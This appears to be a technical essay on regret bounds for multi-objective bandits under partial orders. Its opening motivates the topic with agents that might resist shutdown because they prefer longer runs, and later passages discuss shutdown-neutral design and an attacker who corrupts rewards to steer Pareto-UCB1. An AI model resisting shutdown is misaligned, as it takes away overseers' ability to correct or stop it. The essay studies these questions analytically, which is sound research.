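# Regret Guarantees for Agents with Only a Partial Order over Outcomes

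## Partial orders, vector rewards and regret

A regret guarantee is an upper bound on how much a learning agent loses, over many choices, compared with a benchmark such as always making the best choice. Most such guarantees assume that a single number measures how good each outcome is, so that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. Many problems do not fit this assumption. For example, one cancer treatment may shrink a tumour more than another but also do more damage to the surrounding healthy tissue, and a doctor may have no fixed rule for weighing the two effects against each other. Decision theorists describe such cases with a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, while learning theorists use reward vectors, which contain one number for each objective.

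Designers sometimes want an agent to leave some outcomes unranked. An agent that prefers longer runs to shorter ones has a reason to resist being switched off, and leaving the two unranked removes that reason. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length.

If an agent ought to leave some comparisons unresolved, a proof that it learns well could show that it respects the rankings it does have and rarely accepts an outcome when a plainly better one is available. It is much less clear that the proof would show anything about the unranked pairs, because an agent can avoid every plainly worse outcome and still resolve all the comparisons it ought to leave open.

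### Incomparability and indifference

Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, sort pairs of options by the directions in which this relation holds. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the two options are incomparable. The relation also has to be transitive, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z give x ≽ z. (Strict usage calls such a relation a preorder and keeps "partial order" for one without ties between distinct options; the looser sense, with ties allowed, is enough for what follows.)

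An agent may pick either option when it is indifferent or when the options are incomparable, so a single choice does not distinguish the two cases, but slightly improving one option does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a legal career with slightly more pay would have to be better than the musical one. Most people do not judge that it is, so the original careers were not equally good. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version of this argument, about preferences rather than values, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The improvement must be small because a large enough one could make the legal career better even if the original careers were incomparable.

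Philosophers dispute what the argument establishes. Ruth Chang holds that the two careers stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". John Broome and others reply that the case is vague, like borderline baldness. On their view, one career is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. A designer who stipulates a partial order can ignore much of this, since the designer put the gaps there. The vagueness reply still bears on how to judge an agent that later settles on a complete ranking. Such an agent has made the original order more precise if that order was merely vague, but has added a preference nobody gave it if the options were incomparable.

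Gaps can also come from missing information. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) compares models with such gaps to models whose gaps no amount of questioning would close. In an example of the first kind, an analyst knows only that a person prefers the scores (0,0,2) to (0,4,0), and assumes that a score two options share doesn't affect how they compare. It follows that the person prefers (3,0,2) to (3,4,0), but nothing follows about (1,1,1) and (0,2,2), though further questions could close that gap. In an example of the second kind, one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and doesn't fall short by 2 or more on any of them. Then (0,0,2) and (1,1,0) are incomparable even though the analyst knows everything about both, because (1,1,0) falls short by 2 on the third criterion and (0,0,2)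 does worse on the other two.

A completion of a partial order ranks all the options, keeping every ranking in the partial order and filling in the missing ones. Every partial order has at least one completion. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) restates the result from order theory that a partial order consists of exactly the rankings that all its completions share. So when a partial order leaves two options incomparable, its completions can rank them in either order.

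### Many utility functions in place of one

The classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern is about an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and if mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes their ranking (the independence axiom), then there is one utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries. The completeness assumption has long been distrusted. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes Robert Aumann's verdict that it is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

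*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of lotteries. It looks for a utility function that gives lottery p a higher expected utility than lottery q whenever the agent strictly prefers p, and equal expected utilities whenever the agent is indifferent. The converse fails, because p can also have the higher expected utility when the two lotteries are incomparable. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which was false as stated but true for orders defined by finitely many linear functions. That case includes reward vectors.

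A representation that works in both directions came forty years after the first paper. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replaced the single function with a set U of utility functions:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set. Two lotteries are incomparable when each has a strictly higher expected value than the other under some function in the set. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists if and only if the preferences satisfy independence and continuity, provided the possible prizes form a compact space, as any finite list does.

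One half of the proof uses the fact that expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so mixing p and q with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their expected utilities under every u without changing its sign. The other half is geometric. By independence and continuity, the differences p − q for all ranked pairs generate a closed convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. For any point outside such a cone, some linear function is non-negative on the whole cone and negative at that point. Each of these functions is an expected utility, and together they make up U. This set is not quite unique, since adding a weighted average of its members leaves the order unchanged.

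Most of the trouble for regret guarantees arises because maximizing a one-way function always selects an undominated option, meaning that no available option is strictly better in the partial order. An agent can therefore maximize a complete ranking and still choose faultlessly by the standard of a partial order. But, as Gorno and Monteiro stress, one cannot recover the partial order from the function, because equal values may represent either indifference or incomparability.

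### Reward vectors and ordering cones

With reward vectors, the set U is finite and contains one utility function per objective, which returns the vector's entry for that objective. In the Pareto order, as *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026) defines it, one vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the options that no available option dominates.

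The running example has four options and two objectives. Options that a learner can choose repeatedly are usually called arms. The last three columns give each arm's weighted sum when the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w.

| Arm | Reward vector | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
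| D | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, raised | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

C dominates D, and every other pair among the four is incomparable, so the Pareto set is A, B and C. But no weighting puts C first, because either A or B always scores at least 0.5. In the variant with C raised to (0.6, 0.6), C comes first whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The difference comes from lotteries. A fair coin toss between A and B yields (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates the original C, although neither A nor B does alone. The raised C dominates the coin toss. So the original C is dominated only if random mixtures count as options. *FraPPE* (Das, Shukla and Basu, 2025) counts them, and looks for undominated probability distributions over arms as well as undominated arms.

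Any weighted sum with both weights above zero gives a completion here. So does the crude rule that scores A, B and C at 1 and D at 0, and its top-scoring arms are exactly the Pareto set. But this rule treats A and B as tied, so a small improvement to A would have to break the tie.

The Pareto order counts a change as an improvement only if no objective gets worse, which is often too cautious. *Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers people choosing among AI models that differ in accuracy, robustness and reasoning. They can say which trade-offs they would accept but cannot give exact weights. An ordering cone encodes such partial knowledge as the set of changes that count as improvements, so x is at least as good as y when x − y lies in the cone. The cone is often written as the set of all changes z with Wz ≥ 0, where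 each row of the matrix W is a set of weights under which the change must not reduce the weighted sum of the objectives. If W is the identity matrix, the cone is the set of vectors with no negative entry and the order is the Pareto order. If W has a single row, the cone is a half-space and outcomes are ranked by an ordinary weighted sum. Cones in between express trade-offs that the designer has only partly fixed.

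In the running example, let the admissible weights on the first objective run from 0.45 to 0.55. A and B are now worth at least 0.45 under every admissible weight and C is worth 0.4, so both beat C, but A and B remain incomparable with each other. The width of the range also determines how much A's first reward must increase before A beats B. Here, that reward must exceed about 1.22. Under the Pareto order, no increase in that reward is enough. When the range shrinks to the single weight 0.5, A and B have equal value, and raising A's first reward to 1.01 puts A ahead.

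The choice of cone can determine whether being undominated says much about an option's quality. In *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Ararat and Tekin (2021) compare four radiotherapy plans, scored by their effect on the tumour (1 is best) and by damage to nearby tissue (0 is best and −1 is worst). The scores are (0.8, −0.3), (0.9, −0.5), (0, 0) and (1, −1). Under the Pareto order, all four are undominated, including (0, 0), which does nothing, and (1, −1), which completely destroys the surrounding tissue. If each objective must have a weight of at least about 0.29, only the first two remain undominated. Ararat and Tekin also suggest a use for cones narrower than the Pareto cone, which leave more pairs incomparable. In drug discovery, a narrow cone lets more molecules advance from cheap, unreliable simulations to the laboratory.

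### Scalar regret

In a bandit problem a learner faces a fixed set of arms whose average rewards it does not know. In each round it chooses one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm only. When rewards are single numbers, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t)),

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is that of the arm chosen in round t.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. A learner that picks between them by tossing a fair coin gets on average 0.1 less per round than one that always chooses the better arm, so its expected regret is 100 after a thousand rounds and 100,000 after a million. A better method is to choose the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often. The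 learner then chooses the worse arm mostly while that arm's margin still covers the gap of 0.2, so over T rounds it does so a number of times proportional to log T / 0.2². Each such choice adds 0.2 to the expected regret, so regret grows like log T / 0.2, and log T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. Ma and colleagues recover this classical logarithmic rate as the one-objective case of their own bound.

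Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round goes to zero. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) states as a lemma that, if there is one best arm and regret is sublinear, the expected number of times the learner chooses any other arm becomes a vanishing share of T. This is because each of those choices adds at least some fixed amount to the regret, so making them at a steady rate would keep the average loss from going to zero.

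The formula measures regret against the best arm, but none of A, B and C is best. Researchers have used several other benchmarks instead, including Pareto regret, which counts only the margin by which some arm beats the chosen one on every objective.

### Certification and three meanings of "unresolved"

A bound certifies a property if every policy that meets the bound has the property, where a policy is a rule for choosing arms based on what the learner has seen. A proof of certification must therefore cover all such policies, while one counterexample is enough to refute it. Sublinear scalar regret certifies that choices of the worse arm become rare, but not that they stop. For example, a learner that knows which of two arms is better but takes the worse one in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops choosing the worse arm, yet its regret grows only with log T.

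Applying the test to unresolved comparisons requires specifying the property. People who want an agent to leave a comparison unresolved may want any of three properties.

They may want the agent to have no strict preference between the options. Consider a policy that chooses A in every round. It never picks a dominated arm, so it meets any regret bound that counts only dominated choices. An agent that prefers A would follow this policy, but an agent with no preference might also follow it out of habit. No record of choices among these four arms can distinguish the two agents. One would have to offer other choices, such as a slightly improved B or a small fee for switching.

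They may instead want the agent to choose at random and give up no reward to shift the odds. Designers of shutdown-neutral agents train for something close to this, except that those agents choose between run lengths rather than arms. The policy that always chooses A does not behave this way. Choosing at random is not enough either, because an agent that tosses a coin between A and B but would give up reward to load the coin has a preference. Cailloux and Destercke cite Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same pair repeatedly often vary their choice, which Tversky attributed to momentary fluctuations in how they evaluate the options. Random choice can also lower reward. If C is raised to (0.6, 0.6), an even mixture of A and B does worse on average than C on both objectives.

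Designers may instead want the agent to hand the choice to a person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can defer to that person. Deferral can sometimes be observed. Cailloux and Destercke report a proposal to count two options as incomparable for someone who will pay a small price to postpone the decision, and an agent that accepts a small loss in order to ask would be doing something similar. A learner in a standard bandit problem cannot defer because it must choose an arm in every round, so a bound on its regret tells us nothing about deferral unless asking is one of the arms.

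## Pareto regret and why pursuing one objective keeps it low

In the running example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.4, 0.4) and D = (0.2, 0.2), no arm is best, so scalar regret has no benchmark. *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms* (Drugan and Nowe, 2013) introduced Pareto regret for such cases. A second form, introduced ten years later, compares total rewards instead of single choices, and the two forms can give different results for the same policy.

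### Regret summed round by round

Take an arm and add the same amount to every entry of its average reward vector. The arm's Pareto gap is the amount at which other arms stop dominating the raised vector. As a formula,

Δ(a) = max_b min_j (μ_j(b) − μ_j(a)),

where μ_j(a) is the average reward of arm a on objective j. The maximum runs over all arms b, including a itself, so the gap is never negative. Per-round Pareto regret adds up the gaps of the chosen arms:

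R_round(T) = Σ_t Δ(a_t).

Pareto regret differs from scalar regret because it takes the minimum over objectives. A scores 0.8 higher than D on the first objective but 0.2 lower on the second, so A contributes nothing to D's gap. C scores 0.2 higher than D on both, so D's gap is 0.2. The gaps of A, B and C are zero. A learner therefore incurs regret of 0.2 each time it chooses D and none otherwise.

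Drugan and Nowe also gave an algorithm, Pareto-UCB1, which extends the optimistic rule for single rewards to vectors. It works as follows.

1. Choose every arm once.
2. For each arm i, compute the average of the reward vectors seen so far and add the same margin to every entry. The margin is √(2 ln(t·(dP)^{1/4}) / n_i), where t is the number of rounds so far, n_i the number of times the learner has chosen arm i, d the number of objectives and P the size of the Pareto set.
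3. Find the arms whose optimistic vectors no other optimistic vector dominates.
4. Choose one of these arms uniformly at random, update its average, and return to step 2.

The margin depends on P, which a learner does not normally know. Drugan and Nowe suggest using the total number of arms instead, which makes the margin slightly wider.

To see why this works, suppose the algorithm chooses a dominated arm. Then one of three things must have happened: some undominated arm has had unusually bad luck, the dominated arm has had unusually good luck, or the dominated arm's margin is still more than half its gap. Bad and good luck of this size become rare so quickly that they add only a constant to the expected count. The margin shrinks below half the gap after about 8 ln(T·(dP)^{1/4}) / Δ² choices of the arm. Each choice costs Δ, so the expected regret is at most

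Σ 8 ln(T·(dP)^{1/4}) / Δ(i) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ(i),

with both sums over the dominated arms. In the running example only D contributes. Over a million rounds the bound comes to about 571, against 200,000 for a learner that always chooses D, and it allows about 2,860 choices of D in total. The rest of the time the algorithm picks A, B and C at random, each in about a third of the rounds.

### Regret on total rewards

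The per-round form assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent may set the rewards in any way, so there are no fixed averages and no fixed Pareto set. Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, therefore compare totals. They add up the reward vectors the learner received and, for each arm, those it would have received by choosing that arm in every round. They then measure how much the learner's total must be raised before it becomes incomparable with every undominated total.

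Their wording fails in three cases, which *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* (Guan and Xu, 2026) lists. First, suppose the learner's total is (0, 0) and the only undominated total is (1, 1). Raising both zeros by the same amount gives a vector that is below (1, 1), equal to it or above it, but never incomparable with it. Second, if the undominated total is (1, 2) instead, every amount strictly between 1 and 2 makes the vectors incomparable, so there is no smallest such amount. Third, if two arms have identical totals, each disqualifies the other, which can leave no undominated arm. The 2013 definition of the gap, read literally, also has the first fault. C and D lie on the same diagonal, so no equal increase in D's two rewards makes D incomparable with C.

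Guan and Xu's repair merges identical totals and looks for the point at which no arm's total still dominates the learner's raised one. The result is a formula that always has a value:

R_total(T) = max(0, max_i min_j (G_j(i) − S_j)).

Here G_j(i) is the total reward arm i would have given on objective j, and S_j is the learner's total on that objective. Cumulative Pareto regret is thus the largest amount by which a single fixed arm beats the learner on every objective at once.

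The table gives both forms for several policies in the running example, ignoring noise.

| Policy | Per-round regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, always B or always C | 0 | 0 |
| Always D | 0.2T | 0.2T |
| A in half the rounds, D in the other half | 0.1T | 0 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin between A and B, with C raised to (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.1T |

When a learner keeps to one arm the two forms agree. They come apart once it mixes, and they do so in both directions.

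A learner that alternates between A and D averages (0.6, 0.1) per round. No single arm beats that average on both objectives, so the learner's cumulative regret is zero, even though it chooses D, a dominated arm, half the time. Its regret would still be zero if it chose D in three quarters of the rounds, because its average of (0.4, 0.15) would tie with C on the first objective.

The fair coin shows the opposite disagreement. Its per-round regret is zero, because neither A nor B adds any, but its cumulative regret is positive, because the raised C beats the coin's average by 0.1 on both objectives. The cumulative form thus penalizes a learner for choosing at random between two incomparable arms. If the learner takes A in a share p of the rounds and B in the rest, its cumulative regret per round is the smaller of 0.6 − p and p − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. This is highest when p is 0.5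 and falls to zero once the learner takes either arm in at least 60 per cent of the rounds. Cumulative regret is therefore a bad test of whether an agent is neutral between A and B, since a neutral agent would score worse than one that strongly favours either arm.

The loss is real if the total reward matters. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Davoodi and Maghsudi, 2025), which proposes its own regret covering every undominated arm, describes the geometry. If a third arm lies below the line between two others, as the original C does, some mixtures of those two dominate it. If it lies above the line, like the raised C, no mixture of them dominates it. Whether a loss of 0.1 per round is a reason to give up the coin depends on whether rewards from different rounds add up. Advertising revenue does, but this is less clear for outcomes that each stand alone.

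Pareto-UCB1 shows how much the two definitions of Pareto regret can differ. With C raised, it chooses A, B and C about equally often and averages roughly (0.533, 0.533), while choosing only C gives (0.6, 0.6). Its per-round regret still grows only logarithmically, which is close to optimal, but its cumulative regret grows linearly, like T/15.

### One objective is enough

Despite these differences, both forms share a property that matters more for incomparable options: a learner can keep either one low by attending to a single objective. The proof for the cumulative form takes two lines. For every arm i and every objective d,

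min_j (G_j(i) − S_j) ≤ G_d(i) − S_d ≤ max_k G_d(k) − S_d.

The right-hand side is the ordinary regret on objective d and does not depend on i, so taking the maximum over i gives R_total(T) ≤ max(0, R_d(T)).

The same argument, with average rewards in place of totals, shows that each arm's Pareto gap is at most its shortfall on any one objective. Summing over rounds then bounds the per-round form of Pareto regret by the regret on that objective. Regret under any fixed weighting of the objectives is also an upper bound, because the smallest number in a list never exceeds a weighted average of the list.

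Xu and Klabjan used the inequality to design an algorithm. It picks any one objective, ignores the others, and runs a standard single-reward method. This is an optimistic rule if average rewards are fixed, or a randomized rule called EXP3.P if an opponent sets the rewards. Expected cumulative Pareto regret is then of order log T in the first case and √T in the second, as in ordinary bandit problems. They show that no algorithm can do better than these orders on every problem. In the adversarial case, this is because Pareto regret equals ordinary regret when every objective carries the same reward, so the known lower bounds apply.

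Guan and Xu point out a small gap in the step from ordinary regret to Pareto regret. In an adversarial problem, a learner that switches between arms can beat every fixed arm on the chosen objective, so its regret on that objective can be negative, but Pareto regret is never negative. An upper bound on average regret may therefore miss bad runs, because negative regret in good runs offsets them. The average of the positive part of the regret has to be small, and not every standard guarantee ensures this.

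The single-objective method is also less vulnerable than Pareto-UCB1 to one kind of attack. Xu and Klabjan describe an attacker who targets a dominated arm and lowers the rewards the learner sees whenever that arm is not in the learner's estimated Pareto set. With reductions whose total grows only like log T, the attacker can make Pareto-UCB1 choose the target arm in all but about log T rounds, so its regret grows linearly. A designer who cares about Pareto regret therefore has practical reasons to prefer an algorithm that uses only one objective.

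In the running example, such an algorithm settles on A if it pursues the first objective. It ranks the arms by their first reward, so its ranking is complete, and no increase in B's second reward would change its choices. Yet it meets a Pareto regret bound of order log T in both forms. By the definition of certification, this policy shows that a logarithmic bound on Pareto regret certifies neither that an agent lacks a strict preference between A and B nor that it chooses randomly between them.

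*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) uses the same three vectors as A, B and C to show a practical drawback of pursuing one objective. If a later application requires a reward of at least 0.3 on both objectives, only C qualifies. But C is second-best on each objective, so a learner that pursued either one tried C only while exploring and may have little data on it.

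### Committing to one arm as fast as possible

If one objective is enough, the learner can pick the easiest. This is the idea behind an earlier 2026 paper by Guan and Xu, *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* An objective is easy if its best arm leads its second-best arm by a wide margin. The largest such lead over all objectives is called g. In the running example, A leads C by 0.6 on the first objective and B leads C by 0.6 on the second, so g is 0.6.

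The learner does not know which objective has the largest lead, so the algorithm searches for it. It keeps upper and lower confidence bounds for every arm on every objective, with a margin of √(2 ln T / n_i) on either side of the average. For each objective, it finds the two arms with the highest upper bounds. It then selects the objective whose two leading arms have the widest margins and tries whichever of the two has the wider margin. Once the leader's lower bound on some objective exceeds the runner-up's upper bound, the algorithm chooses that leader in every remaining round.

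The algorithm's expected per-round Pareto regret is at most 64 K ln T / g plus terms that do not grow with T, where K is the number of arms. The proof rests on three facts, which hold except in rare cases of misleading data. After the algorithm commits to an arm, it incurs no more regret, because an arm that is strictly best on some objective has no gap. Before that, each choice adds regret of at most a multiple of the chosen arm's margin. The search cannot last long, because the algorithm must find a clear leader once the relevant margins have shrunk to about g. With a lead of 0.001 on one objective and 1 on another, the factor 1/g in the bound is 1 rather than 1,000.

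The paper assumes that every arm with the best score on some objective, alone or tied, is undominated and therefore in the Pareto set. It calls this assumption marginal-Pareto consistency. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) violate it because they tie on the first objective but (1, 1) dominates (1, 0). The assumption matters only when arms tie for first place. An arm that is alone in first place on some objective is always undominated, because any arm that dominated it would have to score at least as high on that objective. If every objective has a tie for first place, g is zero and the bound is vacuous.

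The matching lower bound again uses problems in which all objectives have the same reward. Any algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems has regret of at least order K log T / g on them. This order is therefore the best possible in general. It does not depend on the number of objectives, so in terms of Pareto regret, having many objectives makes the problem no harder than having one.

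The new bound is still larger in some cases. For the four arms and a million rounds, it is about 5,900, ten times the bound for Pareto-UCB1, because D is the only dominated arm and its gap is fairly wide. The new bound is smaller when many arms are only slightly worse than undominated ones, since Pareto-UCB1 must rule out each of them separately.

The advantage was often large in experiments. One set of experiments used Spotify music data, with genres as arms and six objectives such as popularity and danceability. On groups of ten genres with several deceptively good ones, the committing algorithm's regret after a million rounds was about 3, against about 2,585 for Pareto-UCB1. Guan and Xu tuned the margins of their own algorithm but took the other algorithms' settings from the original papers, so tuning may explain part of the difference. They also measured how far the chosen arm's worst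 objective fell below the best worst-case score available. On the Spotify groups with clearly separated arms, this shortfall totalled about 223,000 for the committing algorithm and 125,000 for one that used a range of weighted sums, even though the weighted sums had far higher Pareto regret. On three of the six kinds of group, the committing algorithm did best on both measures. So committing to one arm sacrifices the other objectives in some cases but not others, and Pareto regret can be low either way.

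In the adversarial setting the result is starker. Guan and Xu's September paper determines the best worst-case rate for cumulative Pareto regret. Let U be the largest total reward that any arm collects on any one objective. With at least four arms, six rounds and two objectives, the rate is

min(U, √(KU)),

up to constant factors. The number of objectives is again absent. One might have expected an easy objective to help here too. Suppose some arm earns the maximum reward of 1 in every round on one objective. If the learner knows which objective this is, it can discard any arm that ever earns less there, and its Pareto regret never exceeds K − 1. If it does not know, regret can grow like √(KT).

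The proof uses a problem in which the learner cannot tell at first which objective is easy. During an opening phase, half the arms give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), so each choice earns a reward on one objective and misses it on the other. Afterwards, one of the two groups turns out to contain the perfect arms, which always give a reward on the objective that counts. The learner could not have known which group this would be, so at least half the time it has already fallen behind on that objective and can never catch up. One hidden arm in that group is also slightly better than the rest on the other objective. By the time the learner has found it, that arm may be ahead of the learner on both objectives.

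The learner can achieve the optimal rate without finding the easy objective. Guan and Xu fix an arbitrary objective before the first round and run Poly-INF, an existing single-reward method, on it. If U is unknown, they use a version that restarts on a larger scale. Their bounds are 10 times the optimal rate when U is known and 100 times when it is not. An agent that pursues only one objective therefore attains the best possible order of Pareto regret in the worst case.

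### Dominated choices that cost nothing

Pareto regret does not penalize any choice among undominated arms, and it also fails to penalize some choices of dominated ones. Suppose the arms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Each of the first two dominates (0, 0), but neither beats it on both objectives, so the gap of (0, 0) is zero and a learner can choose it forever without Pareto regret.

Davoodi and Maghsudi observed that Pareto-UCB1 keeps returning to (0, 0) in this problem. Whenever the learner has tried (0, 0) less often than the other two arms, that arm has the widest margin. Its optimistic second reward then exceeds that of (1, 0) and its optimistic first reward exceeds that of (0, 1), so neither arm dominates it. The learner chooses (0, 0) until it has tried that arm as often as the others, and the cycle begins again. In the long run, the learner takes this worthless arm in about a third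 of all rounds. These choices add nothing to the regret, so the regret bound still holds.

Pareto regret is no use for comparing policies when all arms tie on one objective. If each of the four arms in the running example also earns 0.5 on a third objective, C still dominates D but no longer beats it on every objective, so D's gap falls from 0.2 to zero. Guan and Xu note that, in the cumulative form, every policy has zero regret if all arms earn identical rewards on some objective in every round. The same is true of the per-round form. Near-ties are almost as bad, because an arm's gap is never larger than the difference between its reward and the best arm's on any one objective. If the arms differ by at most 0.01 on some objective, per-round regret cannot exceed 0.01T, however poor the choices are on the other objectives.

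A designer can easily add such an objective by accident, for example by scoring compliance with a rule that every available option satisfies. The extra objective makes the regret of every policy zero, even though it looks like additional caution.

### Counting dominated choices instead

Elahi and colleagues study Pareto-violation regret, which avoids this by counting the rounds in which the learner chose a dominated arm, whatever the size of the gap. Choosing (0, 0) when (1, 0) and (0, 1) are available adds 1 to this regret each time, and so does choosing D, with or without a third objective on which all arms tie.

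The analysis is Bayesian. The learner starts with a probability distribution over possible environments, and regret is an average over that distribution. The first of the two algorithms is a version of Thompson Sampling. In most rounds it draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, works out which arms would be undominated there, and picks one of those at random. With probability 1/√t in round t, it instead explores by choosing uniformly among all arms.

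How well this does depends on how easily the learner can tell the possible Pareto sets apart. Elahi and colleagues take two different Pareto sets that the learner still considers possible, and compare the distributions of rewards it would expect from each arm under one and under the other. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. The separation κ is the square of this distance, averaged over arms and over pairs of candidate sets. Under uniform separation, κ stays above a fixed positive number whatever the learner has seen. The expected number of dominated choices is then at most

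(2 + 2H/κ) √T,

where H is the entropy of the Pareto set under the initial beliefs, a measure of how uncertain the learner is about it at the start. The reasoning is that a learner which still confuses two Pareto sets gains information at a rate proportional to κ whenever it explores, and there are only H units of information to gain.

If the separation decays with time like t^(−β), the same algorithm has sublinear regret as long as β is below 1/2. The second algorithm, Information-Directed Sampling, extends this to β below 1. In each round it picks the mixture of arms with the smallest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information. Thompson Sampling can match this range if the designer knows how the separation decays and adjusts the exploration accordingly.

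Some dependence on κ is unavoidable. For every κ up to 1/8, Elahi and colleagues construct a problem with two arms and two objectives in which every algorithm makes at least (1/32)·min(T, 1/κ) dominated choices on average. In one of their examples, one arm always yields (1/2, 1/2) and the other yields either (1, 1) or (0, 0). The chance of (1, 1) is 1/2 + δ in one environment and 1/2 − δ in the other, which makes κ equal to 2δ². If δ is 0.01, κ is 0.0002 and the lower bound reaches about 156 dominated choices by round 5,000. The upper bounds are sublinear but much looser. If both environments are equally likely at the start, the bound for Thompson Sampling exceeds the number of rounds until about round 48 million, and the one for Information-Directed Sampling until about round 28,000, so each rules nothing out before then.

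Counting violations makes it harder for an agent that pursues one objective to keep its regret low, but only when arms tie on that objective. A learner that considers only the first objective has no reason to prefer (1, 1) to (1, 0), and if it keeps choosing both, its violation count grows linearly. In the running example, however, A alone has the highest value on the first objective, so a learner that pursues that objective soon settles on A and seldom chooses a dominated arm again. Pareto-violation regret is therefore a better test of whether an agent respects the comparisons in its partial order, but not of whether it leaves incomparable outcomes unranked.

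It also ignores the size of a shortfall, so an arm that falls short by 0.001 on one objective counts the same as one that falls short by 1 on both. Elahi and colleagues therefore analyse the ordinary gap as well, and find that the learner then has to keep track of more than the Pareto set. Their example has two environments. In one, three arms yield (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2.2, 2.2), and in the other, the first two arms swap rewards. No arm dominates another in either environment. But if the environments are equally likely, the average rewards are (2, 2), (2, 2) and (2.2, 2.2), so the third arm dominates the other two.

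A learner that averages over its uncertainty would therefore discard two arms it knows are undominated. As with the fair coin between A and B, averaging can turn incomparable options into dominated ones, whether the average is over rounds or over possible environments. Elahi and colleagues avoid this by having the learner work with whole environments rather than averages. For bounded rewards and standard models, Thompson Sampling without extra exploration then keeps Pareto regret near √T, and the learner's beliefs converge on the true Pareto set.

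### Waste and balance

A good defence of these measures is that their designers meant them to detect waste, that is, choices for which a better option was available on every count, and not to protect incomparability. Drugan and Nowe assume that nobody can say in advance which undominated arm is better for the application, so they treat all of them as "equally important". On that assumption, a learner that chooses A every time should incur no regret.

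Pareto regret does not measure how evenly the learner chooses among undominated arms, so their paper adds a separate measure, unfairness, which is the variance in how often the learner chooses each one. In their experiment with twenty arms, four of them undominated, Pareto-UCB1 chose those four in 71 per cent of rounds and divided these almost equally. An algorithm that alternated between weighted sums reached 46 per cent, and chose one undominated arm about twice as often as another. In *Exploration Versus Exploitation Trade-off in Infinite Horizon Pareto Multi-armed Bandits Algorithms* (2015), Drugan and Manderick called losses from dominated arms Pareto projection regret and uneven use of the undominated arms Pareto variance regret. They also changed Pareto-UCB1 so that it chooses every arm in its estimated Pareto set once before estimating again. This forces even use of those arms and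 removes the size of the Pareto set from the regret bound.

Later work bears out the need for a second measure. Xu (2026), in *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits*, starts from the observation that with arms (1, 0) and (0, 1) a learner can choose one almost exclusively at zero Pareto regret. Xu's measure of unfairness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between equal use of all undominated arms and the learner's actual use. It splits exactly into two parts:

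F(T) = −ln(1 − V/T) + KL(equal shares ‖ actual shares),

where V is the number of dominated choices and the actual shares are those among undominated choices. The first part is essentially the violation rate. The second is zero only for perfect balance, and it is about 0.51 for a learner with two undominated arms that chooses one of them nine times out of ten. Xu gives an algorithm whose expected unfairness falls like log T / T, provided that small changes in the average rewards would not alter the Pareto set, and shows that in general no algorithm that is fair on all such problems can do better.

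Balance rules out the agent that settles on A, but it can increase cumulative regret. If C is raised to (0.6, 0.6), a learner that divides its choices equally among A, B and C is perfectly fair in Xu's sense but falls T/15 short of always choosing C on both objectives. In this case, a designer cannot have both perfect balance and sublinear cumulative Pareto regret. Balance also does not show that an agent has no preference, and neither does deciding by coin toss.

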